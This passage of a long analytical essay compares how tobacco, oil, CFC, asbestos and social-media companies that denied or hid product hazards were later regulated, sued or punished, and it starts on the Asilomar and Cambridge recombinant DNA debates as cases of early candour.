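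In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The Frank Statement had in fact denied the charge, but Fuoli and colleagues' experiment suggests that Panzer was right about the value of doubt. Other industries copied the method, as *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026) notes, and fossil fuel companies were among them.

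### What the companies knew

In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, R. J. Reynolds scientist Claude Teague reviewed the published evidence and concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated benzpyrene, a potent carcinogen, from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, and wrote that the company needed a way to remove such compounds. By 1959 he had identified about thirty compounds of the same family, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice.

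Teague's wording was cautious, so these papers don't prove that every executive who signed the Frank Statement knew it was false. In January 1954 the statement may have been closer to reckless overconfidence than to a lie. But the companies kept the same position for more than forty years, and that excuse became weaker every year.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired to defraud the public, in an opinion with more than 4,000 findings of fact. The table is based on the summary in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling.

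| Subject | What the companies knew or did | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | They accepted internally that smoking causes disease | The matter was an "open question" that needed more research |
| Addiction | They studied how nicotine creates addiction and designed cigarettes to sustain it | Smoking was not addictive, and they did not manipulate nicotine |
| "Light" cigarettes | By the early 1970s they knew that smokers compensate by inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes | Light cigarettes were less harmful |
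| Second-hand smoke | They knew it posed a risk and lacked "objective science" for their position | The evidence of harm was doubtful |
| Young people | They aimed marketing at them | They did no such thing |

Kessler also found that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. During the lawsuit, she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven senior managers had broken an order to preserve evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. But the government failed to prove some of its allegations, including that the companies had deliberately held back safer designs.

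The judgment cost the companies little. An appeals court had already decided that RICO allows judges to prevent future fraud but not to confiscate past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words like "light", open their files to the public and publish corrections, but she refused to make them pay for a national programme to help people quit smoking. The corrections ran in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

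Liggett escaped even these orders. In the late 1990s it had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, added disclosures to its packs and helped the states sue its competitors. Its case shows that courts may treat a late confession leniently. But Liggett was a small company that confessed after four decades, with lawsuits pending, so its case is weak evidence of what would have happened to a company that had told the truth in 1954.

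### What each restriction followed

Most of the companies' internal papers became public from 1994 onwards. Several restrictions came much earlier, so exposed deceit is unlikely to have provoked them.

| In force | Restriction | What led to it | Harm or deceit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Warning labels on American packs | The Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking | Harm |
| 1971 | Ban on American television and radio advertising | The same evidence, and concern about children | Harm |
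| 1975 onwards | Smoke-free laws, starting statewide in Minnesota | Non-smokers' complaints, then studies of second-hand smoke | Mostly harm |
| 1998 | Master Settlement Agreement with 46 American states | Medical bills and leaked company papers | Both |
| 2005 | World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco convention | The worldwide death toll and research on company papers | Both |
| 2009 | Power for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco | Long-standing evidence of harm, and the 2006 judgment | Both |

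The first restrictions were mild, and the companies benefited from them. The 1966 label read "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Federal Trade Commission had wanted a label that mentioned cancer and death, but Congress overrode it and barred the states from requiring anything stronger. For decades afterwards, company lawyers could tell juries that smokers had been warned. The ban on broadcast advertising also helped the companies. Since 1967 broadcasters had been required to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette sales fell while these were on the air. When the cigarette commercials stopped, most of the free anti-smoking messages did too.

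Smoke-free laws depended on evidence that smoking harms other people, and the companies disputed that evidence with the methods they had used in the 1950s. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy delayed the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. California banned smoking in most workplaces in 1995, and in 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all workplaces.

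The tobacco companies' deceit became important in 1994. That April, the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers reported on leaked papers from one of them, Brown & Williamson, whose top lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug" in 1963. Mississippi sued the industry that May, and most other states followed. The states would probably have sued without the leak, because their lawyers were already preparing and mainly wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. But juries had rejected smokers' claims for forty years, largely because the smokers had chosen to smoke, and the papers gave later juries a reason to be angry with the companies. Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, calls executives' knowledge the "linchpin" of the tobacco cases and wants courts to examine what AI executives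 knew. Meyer is right that this knowledge made the tobacco companies fear a trial, but omits the states' claim for medical costs.

Contrary to what the backlash claim predicts, Congress failed to pass a bill to regulate tobacco more strictly in 1998, at the height of the revelations. The Senate bill was a tougher version of a national deal that the states and the companies had agreed on in June 1997. It would have given the FDA broad powers over tobacco and fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall fast enough, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. The states then reached a settlement that gave them money, put some limits on marketing and closed the industry's research bodies, but included neither the FDA powers nor the fines.

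The FDA had to wait until 2009 for a law giving it authority over tobacco. Congress cited Kessler's findings in the text of the law, so the exposure of the companies' deceit clearly contributed to its passage. But Philip Morris had also lobbied for it, partly because limits on marketing would make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. The law also forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine.

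Article 5.3 of the WHO convention shows the influence of the tobacco industry's deceit most clearly. It tells governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Few treaties single out an industry in this way, and this one did so because of the industry's conduct. Most of the convention's measures, such as taxes, advertising bans and health warnings, target smoking itself, and a government could justify them by the death toll alone. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* nevertheless credits the exposure of the industry's conduct with helping to bring about the whole treaty. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

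### Does exposing an industry change behaviour?

Public health campaigners have tested this on a large scale through "denormalisation", their term for making smoking, or the companies that profit from it, seem abnormal. In 1998 Florida used money from its own settlement to launch "truth", an advertising campaign that told teenagers how cigarette companies had manipulated them. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that the campaign's budget was $78 million and that the state had cut it to $1 million by 2003. Between 1998 and 2000 the share of pupils who smoked fell from 18.5 to 11.1 per cent in Florida's middle schools and from 27.4 to 22.6 per cent in its high schools. Teenage smoking was also declining elsewhere in the country, so the campaign can't account for all of the decline in Florida.

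A foundation funded by the 1998 settlement took the "truth" anti-smoking campaign nationwide in 2000. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) used annual school surveys of about 50,000 pupils to compare areas where teenagers had seen many of the advertisements with areas where they had seen few. The share of surveyed pupils who smoked fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18 per cent in 2002. After allowing for cigarette prices and other influences, the researchers attributed about 22 per cent of the decline, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign.

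*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* reports on a survey that questioned the same young people more than once. Those who had seen the "truth" campaign were more likely to hold anti-smoking beliefs later, whether or not they had been at high risk of smoking. Philip Morris's rival campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", had no such effect on high-risk teenagers. The company may not have minded, since internal papers show that the industry meant its youth programmes to ward off regulation (*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*).

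In 2012 Ruth Malone, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero reviewed 60 studies of campaigns against the industry. Most suggested that the campaigns reduce smoking and stop some people from starting, but results for several other outcomes were mixed.

It is harder to show that "Truth" worked because it exposed the companies' deceit, since it was also well funded and unusually good advertising. A frank message about harm can evidently work without attacking the industry. The FDA's later campaign, "The Real Cost", mostly ignored the companies and warned teenagers about damaged teeth and skin and the loss of control that comes with addiction. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people and found that the odds of starting to smoke were about 30 per cent lower among those who saw the campaign often.

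Evidence about support for regulation is thinner. Ling, Neilands and Glantz (2007) surveyed 1,528 young American adults and found that those who favoured action against the tobacco industry had about a third the odds of smoking. But non-smokers have less to lose from such action, so the survey can't show that anger at the industry came first. Smoking among American adults had also fallen sharply before the leaks, from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 25 per cent in 1993, a much larger fall than in the following ten years.

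### What the delay was worth

Paying late saved the tobacco companies money, as it did DuPont. At a 5 per cent yearly return, a $100 penalty due 44 years later, as from 1954 to 1998, is worth

100 ÷ 1.05⁴⁴ ≈ $12

at the start. Exposure of the deceit would therefore have had to make the penalty more than eight times larger just to cancel that saving.

The 1998 settlement amounted to about 6 per cent of what Americans had spent on cigarettes since 1954, with both sums discounted to 1954. If half of that spending went to taxes and retailers, the settlement was a little over a tenth of the companies' revenue. The settlement was for $206 billion, which, if paid in equal instalments over 25 years, was worth about $116 billion in 1998, or about $14 billion discounted to 1954. From 1954 to 1998 Americans bought some 24 trillion cigarettes, or 1.2 trillion packs, while the average price rose from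 about 23 cents a pack to about $2. Those sales came to roughly $900 billion, including taxes, or about $240 billion discounted to 1954.

These rough figures leave out about $40 billion for four states that settled separately and all payments after the first 25 years. A tenth of revenue is also a large share of profit. But the companies passed most of the bill on to their customers. On the day of the settlement, the two largest raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. Across the whole market, that increase would bring in about $10 billion a year, more than the average yearly payment.

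Individual smokers collected little money from their lawsuits. Plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005, and only seven of them had collected any money by then, $115 million in all. Exposed deceit increased what the companies stood to lose in court. In 2000 a Florida jury that had found the companies guilty of fraud and conspiracy awarded a group of smokers $145 billion in punitive damages. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 but let former members of the group use the jury's findings in their own lawsuits. About 8,000 of them sued, and they won 71 of the 105 cases that juries had decided by the end of 2013.

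The economist Jeremy Siegel calculated that Philip Morris shareholders earned almost 20 per cent a year from 1957 to 2003, more than those of any other surviving company from the original S&P 500 share index. Part of the reason was that fear of lawsuits kept the share price low, so reinvested dividends bought more shares. So investors had expected a heavier punishment than the company received.

Denial probably preserved many cigarette sales in the early years. Gallup found that 41 per cent of Americans thought smoking caused lung cancer in 1954 and only about half did in 1960, although the evidence was overwhelming by then. Cigarette consumption per adult kept rising until 1963, and the share of Americans who accepted the link reached 71 per cent in 1969, after the Surgeon General's report. None of this measures how many sales the denial itself preserved, since millions of people still smoke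 after decades of warnings.

### Overdue or excessive?

In September 1953 the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Joseph Garland, wrote that if similar data had incriminated a food contaminant that was neither habit-forming nor heavily advertised, "effective counter measures would have followed quickly". He was right about food. In October 1969 the American government ordered the artificial sweetener cyclamate off the market, mainly because some rats had developed bladder tumours after eating very large doses. Cigarettes were killing huge numbers of people at the time, but their warning label was mildly worded.

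Norway passed a law in 1973 that banned all tobacco advertising from 1975, two decades before anyone leaked the American companies' papers. The evidence of harm was enough to justify a rule stricter than any in the United States, where cigarette companies can still advertise in magazines.

By both comparisons, the American response was late and, for a long time, too weak. Most of it is proportionate regulation that was delayed, and denial was one of the main causes of the delay. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* says that no other legal consumer product, not even alcohol, faces such strong rules against its purchase and use. But cigarettes kill more than twice as many Americans as alcohol does, so stricter rules are not a sign of excess.

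There was also some backlash, mainly against the companies rather than their product. The $145 billion award was meant to punish their conduct, and it was far more than the higher court would accept. Article 5.3 and the ban on reviving the industry's research bodies were also responses to deceit, though both are sensible precautions against companies with that record. Public anger at the industry was rarely enough to get cigarettes banned outright where people proposed it. When the board of health in Winthrop, Massachusetts, considered ending tobacco sales in 1997, Philip Morris telephoned smokers to recruit "articulate" opponents, according to *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*. Between 200 and 400 people came to the hearing, and most of them opposed the ban.

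## Do fossil fuels, ozone-destroying chemicals, asbestos and social media fit the pattern?

The four cases fit the pattern only in part. Oil companies disputed climate science for decades and still face milder American rules than the damage would justify. DuPont also disputed the ozone science, then gave up the chemicals at little cost. American asbestos makers mostly hid what they knew, and lawsuits bankrupted the largest of them before any regulator tried to ban the product outright. Meta's internal messages have badly hurt it in court, but parents' fears seem to be a bigger reason for the age limits that governments are putting on social media.

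### Exxon's forecasts

In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect and the warming it could cause. Exxon then paid for serious research of its own. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested that research in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They compared 16 temperature projections, from 12 documents dated between 1977 and 2003, with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 (63 per cent) matched within the margin of error. Several documents held more than one projection, and counting each graph or table once gave ten out of 12 (83 per cent). On average the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government scientists expected 0.19°C.

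Supran and colleagues also measured how far each forecast improved on assuming that nothing would change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no warming)

The Exxon projections averaged 67 per cent on a measure where a perfect forecast scores 100 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

In public, Exxon emphasised doubt. An internal memo from 1988 set out the strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon had projected in 1982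 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check their arithmetic against the documents. Their findings also weaken the popular story that Exxon hid the hazard. The company denied it much more than it concealed it. Five of the 12 documents were published scientific papers, and Exxon's forecasts were about as good as everybody else's, so a senator in 1990 did not need the company's memos to find out whether burning oil warms the planet.

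### A mild response to a long denial

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The European Union started charging power stations and factories for their emissions in 2005. The first American greenhouse gas limits for cars followed in 2010, after several states had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won in the Supreme Court. Journalists didn't publish the Exxon memos until 2015, so their exposure of the company's deceit can't have triggered either measure.

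The United States has since loosened its climate rules. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and with it the emissions limits for cars. It has also ended its limits on climate pollution from power plants, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit* (2026).

The exposure did lead to lawsuits. New York's attorney general accused Exxon of misleading investors about the cost of future climate rules, and lost at trial in December 2019. Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and Suncor, another oil company, in 2018 over local climate damage. The companies asked the Supreme Court to stop the case, and the court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the ruling (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).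 The justices seemed divided (Ford 2026, *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*). One of the nine had withdrawn, and a four-four tie would let Boulder's suit go ahead. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect the oil companies from such suits.

A rough calculation shows how far all this is from backlash. In 2023 the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. Burning a gallon of petrol releases 8.9 kilograms, which comes to

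0.0089 × $190 ≈ $1.70 a gallon.

The federal tax on petrol is 18.4 cents a gallon, and it pays for roads. Even if the EPA's figure is several times too high, the American response is weak. The nearest thing to backlash is the 2024 laws in Vermont and New York that make large fossil fuel companies pay towards climate damage. But both states charge companies according to their past emissions, whether or not they denied the risk, and the federal government sued in 2025 to block both laws.

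Denial may even have protected the industry by making climate change a partisan issue. In Gallup polls from 1998, slightly under half of both Republicans and Democrats said global warming had already begun. Ten years later, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. When the memos came out, the people most likely to be angry already opposed the oil companies, and the rest had a political reason to dismiss them. Oil companies weren't the only cause of this split. Fuel is also much harder to give up than spray cans.

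Oil companies could still be penalized. The tobacco companies settled with the states 44 years after their first joint denial, and the same interval after Exxon's 1988 memo ends in 2032. So far, though, oil is the clearest example in these histories of a long, well-documented denial that brought little punishment.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. DuPont, the world's largest producer, sold them as Freon. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs harmful. The gases last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, loses it in another reaction and can then react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom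 can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer.

In 1972 DuPont organised research into where the gases went, but it learned of the danger to ozone when everyone else did. Its executives called the theory unproven, and promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. This was a form of denial, but much of the doubt was honest, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

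Restriction still came quickly. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the government banned them for all but essential uses. The ban was precautionary, and it cost little because cheap alternative propellants already existed. The government did not ban CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, which had no such alternative. In 1980 the EPA proposed a limit on the remaining uses. DuPont helped found a lobby group to oppose it, and after Ronald Reagan's election made new rules unlikely, the company abandoned most of its search for substitutes.

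In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. DuPont supported international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont refused to go further. When three senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise, the chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March 1988 that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel announced that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

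The evidence therefore explains the timing of DuPont's final reversal well, while the prospect of substitutes explains why the company could bear it. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and they were a cheap commodity with thin profits. The replacements were harder to make and would sell for several times the price, but no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also wanted the limits to be international, because rules in the United States alone would have lost it business to European competitors. Commercial calculation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the company had no replacement on sale in 1988 and was taking a risk.

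Governments later brought the deadline forward, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. The EPA estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. By that measure, the ban was proportionate. Neither governments nor customers punished DuPont for its fourteen years of argument.

DuPont retreated grudgingly from ozone-destroying chemicals, but it concealed its pollution with PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, for decades. In 1984 it chose to keep polluting and tell nobody. University scientists and satellites were monitoring the ozone layer, while hardly anyone outside DuPont was testing drinking water for PFOA, and the company had no profitable replacement for it. The same management culture produced both responses, so a firm's honesty may depend less on its character than on whether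 others can measure the hazard.

### Asbestos in court

Breathing dust from asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral, scars the lungs and causes cancer. In 1930 two British government investigators reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined. Britain began requiring factories to control the dust in 1932, without any scandal about industry deceit.

American companies, by contrast, mainly concealed the danger. In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest of them, settled with eleven sick workers on condition that their lawyer bring no more such cases. Two years later Sumner Simpson, president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. The companies paid a laboratory at Saranac Lake, New York, for animal studies and kept the right to approve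 what it published. When the laboratory found tumours in mice, the companies had the references to cancer removed before publication in 1951. Johns-Manville put no warning on its insulation until 1964. Until the 1960s few people outside medicine were asking questions that the companies could have answered with a denial.

In 1964 the physician Irving Selikoff published a study showing that insulation workers in the New York area died of cancer at very high rates. The federal government set its first limit on asbestos dust for most American workplaces in 1971, and in 1973 the EPA banned spraying asbestos on buildings as insulation. Neither rule stopped companies from selling asbestos products.

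Lawsuits did much more. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for 33 years before he sued its manufacturers. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour, holding that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product and must warn the people who use it. The ruling did not depend on secret papers, since lawyers only obtained Simpson's letters in 1977. Once lawyers had the letters, juries began to add punitive damages to compensation. In August 1982 Johns-Manville, which was still profitable, filed for bankruptcy because of some 16,500 lawsuits. It eventually gave a trust for victims the right to up to 80 per cent of its shares. Carroll and colleagues found in *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a study for the RAND Corporation, that by 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims, which had cost companies and insurers some $70 billion.

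American asbestos use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a quarter of that by the mid-1980s, before the EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. A court struck down most of that ban in 1991, partly because banning some products would have cost $30 to 40 million for each life saved. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos the country still imported, but gave some chemical plants up to twelve years to stop using it. Industry groups challenged the ban in the same court. The Trump administration said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but dropped that plan in July.

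For a company like Johns-Manville, this is the worst outcome in any of these histories, and concealment clearly contributed to it. Cigarette makers could add the cost of their settlement to the price of a product that addicts kept buying, but asbestos makers couldn't do the same because builders switched to fibreglass. Asbestos workers also had a stronger case than smokers, because nobody had warned them and some of their diseases have hardly any other cause.

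There was probably some backlash too, but it hit the wrong companies. As the main producers went bankrupt, lawyers turned to suing companies that had only used or sold products containing asbestos, and many of these companies had hidden nothing. By the late 1990s, most new claimants did not have cancer.

### What jurors read about Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was exposed faster than companies in the other three industries. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager, leaked thousands of internal pages, including a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on most other questions more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Six months before the leak, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that using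 social apps to connect with people could be good for mental health.

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million. The state had accused Meta of breaking consumer protection law and, according to Good Morning America (2026), of concealing information about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven.

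The Los Angeles jurors had seen many internal documents. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), one Meta document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, replied that no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness, and pointed to Kaley's troubles at home. Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the jurors did not find him credible.

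The award shows roughly how much the companies' conduct added to the damages. Half of it compensated Kaley and the other half was punitive, with $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Jurors could award punitive damages only because they had found "malice, oppression, or fraud", in the words of Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Bad conduct therefore doubled the award, but this isn't a clean measure of the effect of deceit, since malice need not involve lying and the same papers may also have helped to prove negligence. Meta filed an appeal in July, and Google planned to do the same. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta's insistence that teenagers' mental health "cannot be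 linked to a single app".

In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). In a separate case about privacy, hate speech and misinformation, New Mexico jurors found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

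Meta settled the largest case with 51 states and territories on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, had just testified that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted. Meta denies the states' allegations. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if its main rivals accept similar rules, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Texas settled separately for over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

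Meta made about $16 billion in profit in the previous quarter, so the guaranteed sum equals roughly ten weeks' profit. A Stanford law professor quoted in Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) called it "hardly a body blow", but thought some of the changes to the platforms would have been hard to win through legislation. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them and pay for an independent auditor. Its chief legal officer promptly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules, much as DuPont had wanted its competitors bound by the same treaty.

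Thousands of legal claims by families and school districts remain unresolved, and in late October Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were in front of another jury (Euronews' *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms* (2026)).

### Leaked papers or worried parents?

The settlement responds to two different complaints. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists an injunction against false or misleading statements about safety features, which addresses deception. The time limits, the night-time block and the ban on cosmetic surgery filters address concerns about what the apps do to children, and a state might have wanted them even from an honest company. But the states had to sue under consumer protection and privacy laws, which made evidence of deception valuable. Their case would have been much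 weaker without the internal studies.

In November 2024, Australia passed the first national ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, even with a parent's permission, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for age limits in late 2025, and Spain did so in early 2026. The lower house of the French parliament voted in January 2026 to ban under-15s from social media.

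Worry about children explains these laws better than the leaks do. The Australian campaign took off in 2024, three years after Haugen's disclosures. The premier of South Australia has said he acted because his wife had read *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers. The Australian law also covers TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and other platforms, regardless of what each company knew or said. Many American schools and states have restricted phones in classrooms, which is unlikely to be meant as punishment for Meta's memos. In Washington, where Haugen testified, the Senate passed a child safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse.

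The leaks must have had some influence, since campaigners quote them constantly and the leaks make Meta's reassurances easy to dismiss. They probably made a popular policy easier to pass, but parents would have been anxious without them.

These age limits are also the best candidates for backlash among the four cases, because the science is less settled than the political support for them. In 2023 the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. A ban that parents cannot waive goes well beyond that finding. Its defenders would call it a precaution, and governments have long restricted children on thinner evidence than they would need to restrict adults.

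### How long restriction took

The table uses the earliest internal evidence that historians or courts have found, so later discoveries could lengthen some of the delays. CFC makers and Meta faced binding rules soonest. Outsiders discovered the ozone problem, so no company could delay the news, and Haugen leaked Meta's research within two years of the 2019 slide. Asbestos took longest to be restricted. Its makers controlled much of the research, and the first victims were their own workers. With only four industries to compare, these explanations are no more than plausible. But longer denial clearly did not bring harsher rules, since oil companies disputed the science for more than 25 years and the United States has withdrawn the limits it eventually set.

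| Industry (company) | First internal evidence | Public denial | Binding restriction | Years since first evidence | Years since denial began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels (Exxon) | 1977 | 1988 to 2015 | European carbon market, 2005 | 28 | 17 |
| | | | US limits for cars, 2010 (revoked 2026) | 33 | 22 |
| CFCs (DuPont) | 1974, when outside chemists published | 1974 to 1988 | US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | 4 | 4 |
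| | | | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | 15 | 15 |
| Asbestos (Johns-Manville) | 1933 | Mainly concealment | US workplace dust limit, 1971 | 38 | Not applicable |
| | | | US ban on chrysotile, 2024 | 91 | Not applicable |
| Social media (Meta) | 2019 | 2021 to 2026 | Australian age limit, 2025 | 6 | 4 |
| | | | Settlement with US states, 2026 | 7 | 5 |

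## Have industries that admitted hazards early fared better?

Some industries that admitted hazards early have fared better, but probably only partly because of their candour. Molecular biologists publicly warned about their own experiments in 1974, and Congress never passed a law to regulate the work, although several cities did. Nanotechnology's funders and researchers discussed its risks early because they feared another controversy like the one over GM crops. They met little public anger, but about half the public had never heard of nanotechnology. Airlines keep danger out of their advertising, while independent investigators publish their findings on the causes of crashes.

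### The biologists' warning

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described her next experiment to a summer course on Long Island. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course instructor telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the plan and Berg postponed the work.

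Within two years, scientists could join DNA from almost any two sources. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Berg and his colleagues made this request even though nobody had been hurt and nobody outside the field had demanded a halt.

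In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The scientists agreed, with four or five votes against, that most work could restart under safeguards matched to its supposed danger. These safeguards were both physical, such as sealed laboratories, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

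The scientists were open about the hazard but kept control of the decision. Science for the People, a left-wing group of researchers, sent the conference a letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Yi adds that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew about the plans. Critics could reasonably ask whether the people judging the risk also hoped to profit from the technique.

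### Did openness start the fight in Cambridge?

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment. It first had to hold a public meeting, which it announced in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the notice mentioned renovations and research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids", but not recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory would be unsafe, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story about their dispute, "Biohazards at Harvard".

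The article reached the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who held hearings that summer. The city council called a three-month halt, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents that included clerical workers and doctors. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, heard from Harvard and MIT scientists and staged debates between supporters of rival safety rules.

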